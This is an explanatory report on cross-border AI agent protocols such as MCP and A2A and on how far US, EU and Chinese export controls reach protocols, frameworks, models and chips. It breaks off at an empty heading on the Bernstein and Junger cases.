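# Cross-border AI agent protocols and the reach of export controls

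## What an AI agent is made of and what export law covers

An AI agent is a program in which a language model chooses and carries out steps towards a goal, using tools and other software. Agent protocols are published rules for the messages that agents exchange with tools and other agents to send requests and return results, whichever company or country runs them. Export controls are laws that require a government's permission before certain goods, software or technical knowledge go to certain countries, companies or people. For most of their history, they dealt with physical goods such as machine tools and computers. Since October 2022, the United States has also used them to limit China's access to the chips that train and run AI models. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), by the law firm Morrison Foerster, describes this expansion as uneven but steady in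 direction. Agents are hard to fit into export law because their parts can be in several countries at once and the rules differ for each part.

There is no agreed definition of an agent. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 30 widely used products. Its working definition required a product to make at least three tool calls on its own from a general instruction, choose among its tools, have write access to a computer, and handle loosely specified tasks. A tool call is a request to run other software, for instance to search the web or open a file.

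The model only produces text. Ordinary code around it, called the agent framework, turns that text into action. Other writers call this code a "harness", and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) calls the code and tools together "scaffolding". According to *Agents' Last Exam* (2026), mainstream frameworks share one basic loop. The framework loads its standing instructions and the list of tools, assembles the conversation so far, and sends it to the model. If the model's reply is a finished answer, the loop ends. If the reply names a tool, the framework runs the tool, adds the result to the conversation, checks whether the conversation is long enough to need condensing, and repeats the loop.

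### One agent in four countries

Suppose a firm in Shenzhen wants an agent to compare freight prices every morning. It downloads OpenClaw, a popular open-source agent framework, and runs it on an office computer. The agent gets the prices from a tool server in Singapore. If a model provider will accept the firm as a customer, the agent can send requests over the internet to a hosted model, which stays on the provider's computers in Virginia. Alternatively, the firm can use an open-weight model, whose weights (the learned numbers that make up a trained model) anyone may download, and run it on rented chips in a Malaysian data center. Switching between the two takes little work because OpenClaw connects to each provider's model through a separate adapter, and *AgentDecarbonizer* (2026) describes the rest of the program as largely independent of the model service.

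This agent has five parts: a protocol, a framework, a model, computing power, and the company and people who build it. The protocol is the easiest to copy, because anyone who has read it can write software that follows it. The agent in Shenzhen and the server in Singapore can communicate because both follow the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a published specification for connecting agents to tools and data. The specification crosses the border once, and after that only messages that follow its rules need to cross.

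The framework crosses the border as a download, and another copy takes little bandwidth. Replacing it with a different framework may reduce performance, though perhaps not by much. *Claw-SWE-Bench* (Zheng, Han et al., 2026) tested seven frameworks on the same 350 programming problems while holding the model fixed. With the Chinese model GLM 5.1, OpenClaw solved 71.2% of them. nanobot, a deliberately compact framework, solved 68.7%, although its model fees were $525 against OpenClaw's $338. GenericAgent, the weakest of the seven, solved 62.9%. The choice of framework mattered more with Qwen 3.6-flash, another Chinese model, which solved fewer problems in all three: 60.9% in OpenClaw, 52.5% in nanobot and 38.5% in GenericAgent. These results cover only programming tasks, but they suggest that a firm that lost its framework could switch to another with a modest loss of performance if it had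 a strong model, and a larger loss if it did not.

A model is expensive to train but easy to copy, because the finished weights are a file. If the Shenzhen firm picks the open-weight model, that file crosses the border, and anyone who has it can run it and pass it on. If the firm picks the hosted model, the weights stay in Virginia. The firm sends requests and receives answers, and the provider can close its account. At the end of 2025, this control gave a few American companies a strong position. Staufer and colleagues found that nearly all of the 30 agents in their index relied on the GPT, Claude or Gemini model families. But the index covered ready-to-use products and left out frameworks for developers, so it is better evidence of what companies were selling than of what a firm could build itself.

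Computing power is different because it depends on chips, which can't be downloaded. Making another chip requires a factory and its machinery. Chips are typically shipped from a plant in Taiwan to the data center in Malaysia, where they stay. After that, only data move between Malaysia and Shenzhen. Under this arrangement, known as remote access, the firm uses chips in another country over a network without owning or importing them.

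Companies and people also cross borders. An engineer may change employers or countries, and a company may move its headquarters or be bought by a foreign firm. Their knowledge spreads through hiring and teaching, which is slower than copying a file and harder to inspect at a border.

### Items, destinations, end users and end uses

Three US departments control exports. The Treasury runs sanctions, the State Department licenses weapons, and the Commerce Department handles dual-use items, which are commercial products that also have military or similar uses (Cremean, 2025, *AI Export Controls*). Within Commerce, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) controls these items under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 and applies the Export Administration Regulations (EAR). BIS is mainly responsible for AI chips and software.

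BIS's *Part 734*, which defines the scope of the EAR, covers everything located in the United States and everything of US origin, wherever it is. It also covers foreign-made goods if controlled US content makes up more than a set share of their value, usually 25%, or 10% for a small group of embargoed countries such as Iran. For some sensitive items there is no minimum. Software that its owner has published without restriction generally falls outside the EAR.

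Jurisdiction alone does not create a duty to get a license. That depends on four facts:

- **The item.** BIS keeps a Commerce Control List, on which each entry has an Export Control Classification Number (ECCN). Advanced AI chips, for example, come under ECCN 3A090. Anything within the EAR but not on the list gets the label EAR99 and usually needs no license.
- **The destination.** BIS sorts countries into groups. Country Group D:5 contains the countries under a US arms embargo, including China.
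- **The end user.** Some companies need a license because of who they are, and BIS names many of them on its Entity List. When BIS added Huawei in May 2019, Google withdrew official support for its mobile services on new Huawei devices, although Huawei could go on using the open-source layer of Android, as the French consultancy inno3 recounts in *Open and controlled* (2026).
- **The end use.** An otherwise unrestricted item may need a license if the exporter knows that it will go into, say, a missile program.

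An export's destination can differ from the end user's home country. Suppose the Shenzhen firm set up a Malaysian subsidiary to buy chips of its own. The chips would go to Malaysia, but the buyer's parent would be in China. On May 31, 2026, BIS confirmed that a subsidiary of a company headquartered in a D:5 country needs a license for advanced chips wherever the subsidiary operates (*BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities*, 2026).

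Under BIS's definitions, sending an item out of the United States in any manner, including over a network, counts as an export. Sending an item that is subject to the EAR from one foreign country to another is a reexport, as when the Malaysian data center sells its old chips to a buyer in Shenzhen. If the data center sells them to a buyer in Malaysia, that is an in-country transfer, which the EAR define as a change of end user or end use within the same foreign country. All three can require a license.

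A deemed export happens when someone in the United States releases controlled technology or source code to a foreign person who is also in the country. The law treats the release as an export to that person's most recent country of citizenship or permanent residency, even though nothing crosses a border. "Technology" here means technical information, such as the know-how for producing an item. If the model provider in Virginia shows unpublished source code to a Chinese engineer on a work visa, it has exported that code to China, and it needs a license if exporting the code there requires one. The rule covers source code because it shows how software works, but leaves out object code, the machine-readable form in which a program runs, so merely letting a foreign person use a program is not a deemed export.

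The foreign direct product rule extends American export controls to foreign-made items based on how they were made. Without it, the controls would miss most AI chips, because a chip made in Taiwan and shipped to Malaysia need never enter the United States. An advanced chip meets the rule's product test if it is the direct product of listed technology or software that is itself subject to the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), or if it comes from a plant in which some essential piece of equipment, including testing machines, is the direct product of listed American technology or software. A chip that meets either condition and fits the control list's description is subject to the EAR anywhere in the world. This reach depends on American tools being hard to avoid in the chip supply chain, whereas a programmer can write a few thousand lines of agent code on any laptop.

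BIS can regulate some conduct as well as items, but its power over conduct is narrow. US persons, wherever they are, may need a license to support work on nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, missiles, or certain military-intelligence activities, even if no controlled item is involved. These conduct controls do not cover building an ordinary commercial agent for a Chinese company.

### Exporting an item and providing a service

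All these rules are written for transfers, but very little is transferred in the Shenzhen example. The firm rents time on chips that stay in Malaysia, and it may send questions to a model that stays in Virginia.

BIS (2009), an opinion for a company that had asked about cloud services, concluded that providing computing capacity is a service outside the EAR, because the provider ships no commodity, software or technology to the user. The provider did not have to ask about a customer's nationality. But sending the customer controlled software, or unpublished manuals that explain how to use the system, would still be an export. A provider that knew it was directly assisting certain missile, chemical or biological weapons work would still need a license, and Treasury sanctions applied separately.

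Five years later the agency extended the reasoning to software that customers use without downloading. BIS's *Advisory Opinion on Cloud-based Storefronts* (2014) considers a foreign user who sends data to an American server, which processes the data and returns the results. The agency found no export of software, and so no ground for requiring a license, even where the user was a foreign government and the program was encryption software that would have needed a license to ship. It said that technology might still be exported in the process. The opinion suggests that the Shenzhen firm using the hosted model in Virginia receives answers but not the model. But it predates hosted language models by years, and how far it applies to them is still disputed.

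The legal distinction between items and services has begun to shift. In January 2026 the House of Representatives voted 369 to 22 for a bill that would let BIS regulate remote access alongside exports, reexports and transfers, according to *House Passes Remote Access Security Act to Limit Adversaries' Remote Access* (2026). *Remote Access Security Act (RASA)*, an analysis by the think tank IAPS, notes that the bill could also affect how the agency treats access to AI models. BIS then acted under its existing powers. Since November 19, 2026, a supplier has needed a license for advanced chips if it knows that they will go into a data center providing large amounts of computing power to companies headquartered in China or another D:5 country, according to Morrison Foerster. This rule is still formally a control on an item and its end use.

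The European Union and China both keep lists of controlled dual-use goods, software and technology. inno3 describes a catch-all clause in the EU regulation that lets national authorities control unlisted items meant for military use. China's dual-use regulations, in force since December 2024, allow its commerce ministry to control goods made abroad with Chinese components or technology, much as the United States does with American technology. US and EU law broadly exempt published software, but the Chinese texts contain no equivalent exemption, and China's catalogue of restricted technologies includes AI. The Shenzhen firm therefore has to consider American controls on what it brings in and Chinese controls on any agent technology it sends out.

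### What it would mean to contain agent software

To "contain" a part can mean to prevent its spread, delay it or raise its cost. A control prevents the spread if the part never reaches the restricted country or company in usable form. It delays the spread if the part arrives later than it otherwise would. It raises the cost if the part arrives but the user pays more for it, gets less of it or settles for something worse.

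US law does not prescribe any one of these. Before BIS controls an emerging technology, the 2018 statute requires regulators to consider how far foreign countries are developing it, how the control would affect its development in the United States, and how well the control would limit its spread abroad. Applying those factors, Cremean argues that controls on AI hardware bring limited benefits and that many controls on AI software would be ineffective. Whether that is right depends a good deal on which effect one counts, because a chip control that fails to stop a rival but slows it down may still do what policymakers wanted.

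The standard of proof also differs. If an item can be copied as a file, one leak is enough to defeat prevention, because a single set of weights in Shenzhen can supply every company in China. One smuggled server is much weaker evidence that prevention has failed, since the next one needs another shipment and another buyer willing to take the risk. Delay is the hardest of the three to measure because nobody can observe when the part would have arrived without the control, so that date has to be estimated. Costs are easier to see, in rental prices for chips or in the number of agents a firm can afford to run at once. Suppose the Shenzhen firm lost access to the model in Virginia, switched within a week to an open-weight model in Malaysia, and paid twice as much for slightly worse results. The restriction would have prevented nothing and delayed the firm by at most a week, but it would have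 raised the cost of every task the agent performed.

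## How agent protocols connect software across borders

The freight agent in Shenzhen depends on a tool server in Singapore that another company built. Without a shared protocol, programmers would need a separate connector for each pair of model and tool, so five models and twenty tools could require 100 connectors. If all of them follow the same rules, 25 pieces of software are enough, one for each model and each tool. *Towards a Trustworthy and Governable Internet of Agentics* (Xiong, Liu and colleagues, 2026) presents this saving as the practical value of the Model Context Protocol (MCP). The Agent2Agent protocol (A2A) lets one agent give work to another, and the Agent Network Protocol lets agents find and identify each other without a central registry.

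### A tool call over MCP

Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models, introduced the Model Context Protocol (MCP) in late 2024. In MCP, a program called the client sends requests to a program called the server, which offers tools. They exchange short text messages in the JSON-RPC format. Each request contains the name of an operation, its inputs and an ID, and the response repeats the ID so that the client can match the two.

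The current version of MCP dates from July 28, 2026, and it works differently from the one that most older guides describe. Client and server used to begin with a handshake, after which the server could keep a session, or running record of the connection. Model Context Protocol (2026), the project's release notice, explains that the new version drops both. Each request now contains all the information the server needs to process it. For the freight agent, the exchange goes as follows:

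1. **Connection.** The client opens a web connection to the server in Singapore. If the server requires a login, the client first gets an access token, a string of characters that works like a temporary pass, and attaches it to its requests. MCP uses a common web standard, OAuth 2.1, for this step. But the specification's authorization page, Model Context Protocol (2026), leaves the workings of the system that issues tokens out of scope, so the Singapore company decides who gets one.
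2. **Capability listing.** The client can ask which protocol versions and features the server supports. It can also ask for a list of tools, which gives each tool's name and the inputs it takes. The client may store this list and reuse it for a time that the server sets.
3. **Tool call.** The model reads the list and picks a tool, say a search of freight rates. The client then sends a request with the tool's name and the inputs, such as the route and the date. The request must also give the protocol version and the optional features that the client supports.
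4. **Result.** The server runs the search and returns the prices. If it needs something else first, such as a confirmation from the user, it replies that more input is required. The client then sends the original request again with the answer attached.

The agent framework then passes the prices to the model. The Singapore server has no contact with the model at any point.

Each request is complete in itself, so any copy of the server can handle it. If the Singapore company also ran a copy in Frankfurt, two consecutive calls from the same agent could go to different continents. If a server has to keep information between calls, it gives the client an identifier, which the client includes in the next request.

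### A task sent over A2A

Google published A2A in April 2025, and version 1.0, the first stable one, followed in March 2026. Suppose the Shenzhen firm wants a Singapore logistics company's agent to plan a whole shipment, which involves more than looking up prices. Ghumare (2026), in *A2A v1.0*, a guide for developers, describes the steps of such an exchange:

1. **Agent description.** The firm's agent downloads the other agent's Agent Card, a small file at a fixed path on the logistics company's web domain. The card lists the agent's skills, the addresses where it accepts requests and the login methods it supports.
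2. **Authentication.** The firm gets a credential, such as an access token, from the logistics company or another issuer that the company trusts. This happens outside A2A. The firm's agent then attaches the credential to its requests.
3. **Task.** The firm's agent sends a message describing the shipment. The message can contain text, structured data, a file or a link to a file. The remote agent may answer a simple question at once, but for longer work it creates a task with its own ID and a status, such as "submitted" or "working". The firm's agent can check the status from time to time, keep a connection open, or provide a web address to which the remote agent sends updates.
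4. **Result.** When the task is complete, the remote agent returns its output, which A2A calls an artifact. Here that would be the shipping plan. A task can also end because it failed, because the client canceled it or because the remote agent rejected it.

A task can pause if the remote agent needs permission, for example to book space on a ship. If the firm's agent is working for another agent, it can pause its own task and pass the request up the chain until it reaches a person. The protocol does not define what that permission covers. AGNTCY's *Agent Identity and Task-Based Access Control* (2026) quotes the current draft of A2A, which requires the definition to come from the agent's developer, the issuer of the credential or an add-on to the protocol.

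A2A hides the remote agent's internal workings. The Shenzhen firm receives the agent's card, the status of its task and the result, but no information about the agent's model, tools, memory or plan. Companies can therefore work together without revealing how their products are built. Xiong and colleagues point out that hiding these details also makes errors harder to trace and liability harder to assign.

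### Finding agents without a central registry

A2A has no standard registry of agents, so a client needs to know the other agent's domain or find the agent in a catalog. The Agent Network Protocol has a fuller system for discovery, based on decentralized identifiers. Each identifier points to a file containing the agent's public keys, which other agents use to check its signature, and the addresses where it accepts requests. In the protocol's recommended form, the agent's owner puts this file on an ordinary website.

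*Beyond Message Passing* (2026) describes a typical first contact between two agents. Agent A sends agent B a signed request that includes A's identifier. B downloads A's file and checks the signature against the public key in it. If they match, B issues an access token that expires after a set time, and A uses it for later messages. Neither agent needs an account with a central service.

The *Agent Network Protocol Technical White Paper* (2025) describes two ways for agents to find each other. An agent that knows a domain name can download the directory of agents there and follow its links to others, much as a search engine explores the web. Owners can also register their agents with a search service.

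Because this design has no central operator, a government can't order one to remove every Chinese agent. Courts and governments can still order companies to withdraw the domain names and web hosting that the identifiers depend on. Agent B can also refuse to issue a token, but the signature doesn't show whether A comes from a restricted country, since it proves only that A holds the right private key.

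The Agent Network Protocol is also less settled than MCP or A2A. A community group at the World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), the main standards body for the web, published the protocol's white paper as a first draft in May 2025 (W3C, 2025). In July 2026 the group was still discussing how agents should discover one another before they connect, according to a report to its mailing list (Chang, 2026).

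### Who governs the protocols and who uses them

The Agentic AI Foundation now hosts both MCP and A2A. The Linux Foundation, an American nonprofit that hosts open-source projects, announced the new foundation in December 2025. Its founding contributors were Anthropic, which contributed MCP, OpenAI and the payments company Block (Agentic AI Foundation, 2025). Google had given A2A to the Linux Foundation in June 2025, and IBM merged its competing Agent Communication Protocol into A2A that August. A2A moved into the new foundation on August 17, 2026 (Agentic AI Foundation, *A2A joins AAIF’s open agentic stack*, 2026).

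Chinese companies take part in this governance. Huawei and Lenovo joined the Agentic AI Foundation, which oversees the two protocols, in February 2026. They were among 18 new Gold members, along with JPMorgan Chase and American Express (Agentic AI Foundation, 2026). Huawei was able to join despite being on the BIS Entity List. The specifications for both protocols are public.

The large American cloud companies, Amazon, Google and Microsoft, support both protocols. All three endorsed the July release of MCP and let customers run or connect A2A agents on their cloud platforms. MCP's release notice reports close to half a billion downloads a month for its main software kits. The number of users is far smaller, because automated systems often download a new copy each time they build a program. The Linux Foundation's *A2A Protocol Surpasses 150 Organizations, Lands in Major Cloud Platforms* (2026)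 counted more than 150 organizations supporting A2A in April, and the Agentic AI Foundation gave the same figure in August. These organizations may or may not use the protocol regularly.

In China, A2A is already part of consumer products. Huawei uses it to connect Celia, the assistant built into its HarmonyOS operating system, to agents inside other companies' apps. Tencent is using it to connect WeChat to the assistants of Huawei and other phone makers, so that users can ask the assistant to send a message or start a video call. Both companies adopted A2A, which Google designed, although China also has its own agent protocol. However, these links are between a phone's assistant and its apps, so they provide little evidence of how often Chinese agents work with agents abroad.

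### What the messages reveal about the user

To screen requests for export control purposes, a company would need to know who was sending them, from where, and perhaps with which model. The standard fields of MCP and A2A provide very little of this information.

| Information | MCP tool call | A2A exchange |
|---|---|---|
| Software making the request | Name and version, optional and unverified | No standard field |
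| Person or company making the request | No standard field | No standard field |
| Provider of the tool or agent | Server's name and version, optional and unverified | Organization and website, optional |
| Nationality or headquarters | No standard field | No standard field |
| Physical location | No standard field | No standard field |
| Underlying model | No standard field | No standard field |
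| Export control status | No standard field | No standard field |

The MCP entries come from the list of reserved fields in Model Context Protocol's *Overview* (2026), part of the current specification. The *Overview* warns developers not to base security decisions on client and server names, which are self-reported. The freight agent could call itself "my-app" or use the name of a well-known American product, and the Singapore server would process the request the same way.

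Google Cloud's *Package lf.a2a.v1*, a field-by-field reference for A2A, shows that an Agent Card can name the organization that provides the remote agent, but it lists no matching field for the client. According to a 2025 version of A2A's documentation, this is because the messages deliberately contain no user or client identity, and the login on the web connection provides it instead.

A card's owner can sign it to guard against a known fraud in which an attacker copies a trusted card and changes only the address, sending tasks to the wrong agent. In the second part of the guide, *A2A v1.0*, Ghumare (2026) stresses that a valid signature shows nobody has altered the card. The client still has to decide whether to trust the organization behind the card.

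The company receiving the requests may have information about the sender that the messages don't contain. Whoever issued the access token may have a name, a payment card and a billing address on file. The server's operator also receives the network address each request came from, which usually indicates the country of the last machine in the chain. If the Shenzhen firm ran its framework on a rented computer in Malaysia, the Singapore server would receive requests from Malaysia.

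Both protocols let developers add their own fields, so two companies could agree to state the user's nationality in every request. The sender could enter anything there, so someone would still have to check the answer, and other companies could ignore the field.

### The June 2026 gap analysis

*Governance Gaps in Agent Interoperability Protocols* (Kang and Diponegoro, 2026) covers a wider set of missing features. It examines whether a group of agents could use any of five protocols to make decisions under agreed rules, based on the protocols' specifications as of June 2026. The five are MCP, A2A, the Agent Network Protocol, IBM's Agent Communication Protocol, and ERC-8004, a draft standard for recording agents' identities and reputations on the Ethereum blockchain.

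From organizational theory, research on multi-agent systems and corporate governance standards, they derived six requirements:

- **Membership:** rules for admitting and removing participants
- **Deliberation:** a structure for making and challenging arguments
- **Voting:** a way to combine preferences into a decision
- **Dissent:** a record of minority views
- **Human escalation:** conditions for passing a decision to a person
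- **Audit:** a log that reveals tampering and allows others to reconstruct the decision

Each protocol scored two points for every requirement its specification fully met and one for every requirement it partly met, for a maximum of 12. The Agent Communication Protocol and ERC-8004 scored two points each, MCP and A2A scored one each, and the Agent Network Protocol scored zero. No protocol fully met any requirement. Voting, dissent and human escalation were missing from all five.

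The scores make these protocols look worse than they are, because the test measured something they were not designed to do. For example, a client that fetches freight prices does not need to vote. Kang and Diponegoro also acknowledge that the line between "partial" and "absent" is a matter of judgment. They gave A2A no credit for human escalation, even though an A2A task can pause until a person approves the next step, because their definition requires the protocol itself to set the conditions for involving a human. One result is already out of date, because MCP earned its single point for audit partly by keeping sessions, which the July version removed.

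The six requirements did not cover nationality, location or export status, but two of the results still matter for export controls. First, neither A2A nor MCP has a procedure for removing anyone, because an agent joins A2A by publishing a card and MCP has no concept of joining. If the Agentic AI Foundation expelled Huawei, the company's assistant, Celia, could still exchange A2A messages with the apps on a Huawei phone. Second, none of the protocols requires a full, tamper-evident record of who asked for what, so an investigator would depend on whatever logs each company chose to keep.

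Kang and Diponegoro think that developers could close many of the gaps with A2A's system of extensions, but found that nobody had proposed a governance extension in the six months or more since the system became available. They also note that existing protocols can carry messages about votes or membership but cannot interpret or enforce them. The same would apply to a message containing an export license number.

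### Delegation and substitution

The claim that agent protocols let companies "route around" export restrictions could refer to either of two mechanisms, which depend on different things.

In **delegation**, a restricted company sends a task to an agent abroad and receives only the result. Suppose the model provider in Virginia does not accept customers in China. The Shenzhen firm could send its shipping task over A2A to the logistics company in Singapore, whose agent uses the Virginia model under the logistics company's own account. The provider would receive requests from a customer in Singapore. A2A has no field for identifying the Shenzhen firm to the provider, and because the firm cannot see how the remote agent works, it might not know which model did the task.

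The firm would get a shipping plan from this, but no lasting access to the model. It could not choose the model, adjust it or use it for anything the Singapore agent would not do, and it would have to reveal its business to another company. The arrangement would end as soon as the logistics company rejected the firm's tasks or the provider closed the logistics company's account. An account reseller sells more direct use of the model, although the difference shrinks if the remote agent only relays messages.

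Even without A2A, the Shenzhen firm could have emailed the same task to a contractor in Singapore. The protocol makes such delegation cheaper and faster for everyone, including companies under restrictions. Before A2A, according to the Agentic AI Foundation, engineers had to write new integration code for each pair of agents built on different frameworks. With a common protocol, a firm can delegate to a new partner with little or no new code, and an agent can send out thousands of tasks without a person handling each one.

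Delegation can also involve an export in the ordinary legal sense, because an A2A result can include files. If the Singapore agent returned technical drawings subject to the Export Administration Regulations, sending them to Shenzhen would be a reexport, just as emailing them would be.

In **substitution**, the restricted company replaces one model with another and keeps the rest of its agent. If the Virginia provider closed the firm's account, the firm could connect its framework to an open-weight model on rented chips in Malaysia. The Singapore tool server would need no changes because it would keep receiving the same requests in the same format, and no standard field would indicate that the model had changed.

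MCP reduces the work of reconnecting tools when a firm switches models. If the freight agent used twenty tools through custom connectors written for one model, the firm might have to rewrite all twenty connectors. With MCP, it only has to change the link between its framework and the new model. Axios' *Google-backed agentic A2A protocol gets a new home* (2026) describes how shared protocols could push the industry toward systems that work with any model, so that companies can choose providers by cost, speed or performance. The same flexibility helps a company that loses a provider because of export controls.

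Models that share an interface can still differ in quality. In the programming tests by Zheng and colleagues, GLM 5.1 solved more problems than Qwen 3.6-flash even when both ran in the same framework. The quality of the substitute depends on which models the firm can get. But once the firm has a good open-weight model and somewhere to run it, substitution is harder to stop than delegation because the firm no longer needs a partner with an account.

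Both mechanisms require things that a protocol cannot supply. Delegation requires someone abroad who has a valid account and is willing to take the work. Substitution requires either another hosted model whose provider will accept the firm, or model weights and the chips to run them. A2A messages can carry files and links, so one agent could in principle send another a set of weights, but only if it already had them, and neither protocol can supply computing power. If the Singapore server requires an access token, it will reject a request without one, even if the request is correctly formatted.

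### What an inspector at the border could find

Model weights are far larger than the requests an agent sends. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte per parameter, takes up about one terabyte. The sample tool call in MCP's release notice is under 300 bytes. A real request would include an access token and longer inputs, so suppose it is four kilobytes. The model is then as large as 250 million requests. At 10,000 calls a day, the freight agent would take about 68 years to send that much data.

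Requests to a hosted model are often larger than tool calls because the framework resends the conversation so far with each new step. A conversation of 400,000 English characters takes up about 400 kilobytes. It would take 2.5 million requests of that size to add up to as much data as the model itself.

An inspector would have trouble catching even the transfer of a model's weights, because a terabyte is not an unusual amount of data. It takes just over two hours to send over a one-gigabit-per-second connection, and companies routinely move as much when they back up their files. It also fits on a portable drive that a traveler could carry in a pocket. Since the recipient needs only one copy, the inspector would have to recognize the right transfer the first time.

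An inspector can learn even less from requests. A2A requires encrypted web connections (HTTPS) for agents in production, so a network operator at the border can generally tell which computers are communicating and how much data they exchange, but can't read the messages. MCP puts the tool's name in a header, outside the body of the request, where a company's own gateway can use it to route or block calls, but on an encrypted connection outsiders can't read that header either. Even if the inspector decrypted the freight agent's request, it would contain a route, a date and the name of a program, with nothing to show that the sender was Chinese or which model had written it.

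A government that wanted to restrict such requests would therefore have to work through the companies at either end. The model provider can close an account, and the tool company can refuse a token. Each knows its direct customer, but with delegation that customer may be acting for someone else.

It is unknown how much of this happens in practice. MCP's download figures and the Agentic AI Foundation's membership counts do not show where agents' requests start or end. Honeycomb, which sells software-monitoring tools, reports in the MCP release notice that agents now make nearly 20% of the interactive queries on its service each month, but it gives no breakdown by country. Kang and Diponegoro studied specifications rather than traffic. None of these sources measures cross-border agent traffic or documents a restricted company using MCP, A2A or the Agent Network Protocol to evade a control.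 The specifications show that delegation and substitution are technically possible. Measuring how common they are would require account records and network logs from model providers and tool companies, and each company's records may identify only the next company in a chain of agents.

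## Why published protocols and open-source agent code escape export controls

US export law gives an inspector no grounds to stop a copy of the MCP specification or the OpenClaw framework on its way to Shenzhen. Both are public, and BIS leaves most published software and technology outside the Export Administration Regulations (EAR). This holds even if the copy is going to Huawei, because the Entity List restricts only items that the EAR cover.

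### The test for published software

BIS treats unclassified software or technology as published under § 734.7 of the EAR once it is available to the public "without restrictions upon its further dissemination". The rule's examples include libraries, open conferences, public websites and subscriptions that anyone can buy. A draft paper or algorithm that a researcher sends to a journal or a foreign co-author also counts as published, if the researcher intends it to become public once the journal accepts it.

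A developer who posts ordinary code on a public website takes it outside the EAR without having to apply. The developer may charge for the code, as long as anyone who pays can get it. But a company that gives its code only to approved customers, or forbids them to pass it on, has not published it. The exclusion covers only the public version, so private branches of an open-source project remain subject to the EAR, as inno3 points out.

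Research code intended for publication is also outside the EAR, even before release. If a university laboratory builds an agent framework that it intends to publish, but the university then decides to keep the code proprietary, the code comes under the EAR.

Despite the exclusion for published material, BIS still controls published encryption software unless it meets extra conditions. It also controls files that a 3D printer or machine tool can use directly to make a gun, even if they are on a public website. Neither exception covers ordinary agent code, but they show that BIS can control a category of files even when they are public.

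### Drafts of a standard

A finished specification is easy to classify, but the engineers who write it first exchange much unpublished material, and some of them may work for companies on the Entity List, such as Huawei, which belongs to the foundation that oversees MCP and A2A. An American engineer might well hesitate to send a Huawei engineer an unfinished design for A2A's login system.

The Linux Foundation's *The EAR and "Standards-Related Activities"* describes how contributors to open standards took this worry to BIS. They could not tell whether a technical conversation was legal when a listed company took part. After several rounds of guidance, BIS issued a rule in July 2024 that puts such exchanges outside the EAR on three conditions:

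- The engineer releases the material for work on a standard, which includes writing, revising, testing and applying it.
- The material is not on the Commerce Control List, or it falls into one of a few permitted categories, such as certain encryption and satellite technology.
- The standard is already public, or the participants intend to publish it.

BIS chose not to limit the rule to formal standards bodies, so the work of an open-source foundation can qualify. Events where competing companies test whether their products work together also appear to qualify. The Linux Foundation suggests keeping records, such as meeting minutes, to prove that the participants meant to publish.

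The unfinished login design would probably meet all three conditions. An engineer who explained at the same meeting how to manufacture an advanced chip would get no protection, because that technology is on the control list and outside the permitted categories.

### Encryption inside agent software

Agents need encryption because they exchange messages over secure web connections. BIS lists encryption software under ECCN 5D002, which may cover a framework that contains its own encryption functions.

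Published encryption source code is outside the EAR if it uses standard cryptography. According to BIS's *§ 742.15 Encryption items*, a developer who uses non-standard cryptography must also email the agency the code's web address or a copy. Non-standard cryptography is, roughly, a proprietary or unpublished method that no recognized standards body has approved. The Linux Foundation's *Non-Standard Cryptography* describes the same test for open-source projects. If the source code qualifies, so does the publicly available program compiled from it. A published framework that relies on the web's usual encryption therefore needs neither a license nor an email to BIS.

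### Specifications, repositories, private code and paid support

The MCP and A2A specifications are the simplest case. They are public, so the firm in Shenzhen needs no license to use them.

A public code repository works the same way. The firm can download OpenClaw, change it and pass it on, and so can a company on the Entity List. But publishing code does not protect the people who work on it from other laws. According to inno3, the Linux kernel project removed eleven Russian developers from its list of maintainers in October 2024, and the Linux Foundation later explained the issue in a note about US Treasury sanctions. Anyone in Russia could still download the kernel's code.

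Unpublished code is subject to the EAR. If an American company has not published its agent framework, emailing a copy to Shenzhen is an export. An ordinary framework is classified as EAR99, so the company can usually send it to a commercial customer in China without a license, but it would need one if the customer were Huawei. Storing the code on a server abroad is not an export if the company uses strong end-to-end encryption, keeps the keys from third parties and does not intentionally store the code in a Country Group D:5 country.

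Owners can export most agent code to most Chinese companies whether or not they publish it, because BIS has not put it on the Commerce Control List. Publication matters mainly for exports to customers on the Entity List and to embargoed countries, and it would matter more if BIS later listed some kinds of agent software.

Paid support for a listed company is harder to classify. Suppose Huawei hired an American firm to help it run OpenClaw. Export controls would not cover the code or the public manual, but under BIS's definitions, a release can happen in a conversation as well as in a document. The firm's engineers would need a license to share an internal guide or write a private patch for Huawei, because they would be exporting unpublished material to a listed company. They would not need one for advice that only repeats public documentation. Much real support falls between these two cases,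 because clients pay engineers for knowledge that the manual leaves out.

BIS has more control over paid editions that stop working without a license key. It classifies the key the same way as the software it unlocks. If BIS puts a customer on the Entity List after the sale, any later key or renewal needs an export license, even if the original sale did not. A listed company could keep using the public edition of a framework but lose access to the paid one when its key expired.

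The firm would also have to check who owned its customer. In September 2025 BIS extended the Entity List's restrictions to companies at least half owned by listed firms, then suspended the change that November. *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) prolongs the suspension to January 10, 2027. Until then, an unlisted subsidiary can generally buy support, unless the seller knows that the material is meant for the listed parent.

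### PGP and the printed book

The exclusion for public software existed before the encryption disputes of the 1990s, which were about the government's refusal to apply it to encryption.

In 1991 Philip Zimmermann, an American programmer, released Pretty Good Privacy (PGP), a free program for encrypting email. Copies soon spread abroad over the internet. At the time, the State Department regulated strong encryption as a munition, and federal investigators spent about three years examining whether Zimmermann had broken the law. Prosecutors closed the case in January 1996 without charging him.

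Meanwhile, Zimmermann had found a legal way to send the code abroad. In 1995, according to inno3, he had MIT Press publish it as a book, which the munitions rules did not restrict even though they controlled the same text on disk. A reader in another country could scan or type in the pages and compile the program.

In December 1996 President Clinton moved control of nonmilitary encryption exports from the State Department to the Commerce Department. Exporters still needed a license for nearly every country except Canada, and posting code on a website still counted as an export unless the owner blocked foreign access. The new rules kept the exemption for printed code, but officials reserved the right to restrict print that was easy to scan. The government justified treating encryption differently from other software by arguing that it was controlling what the code could do, not the ideas it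 expressed. BIS still gives this reason in § 742.15.

### *Bernstein* and *Junger*

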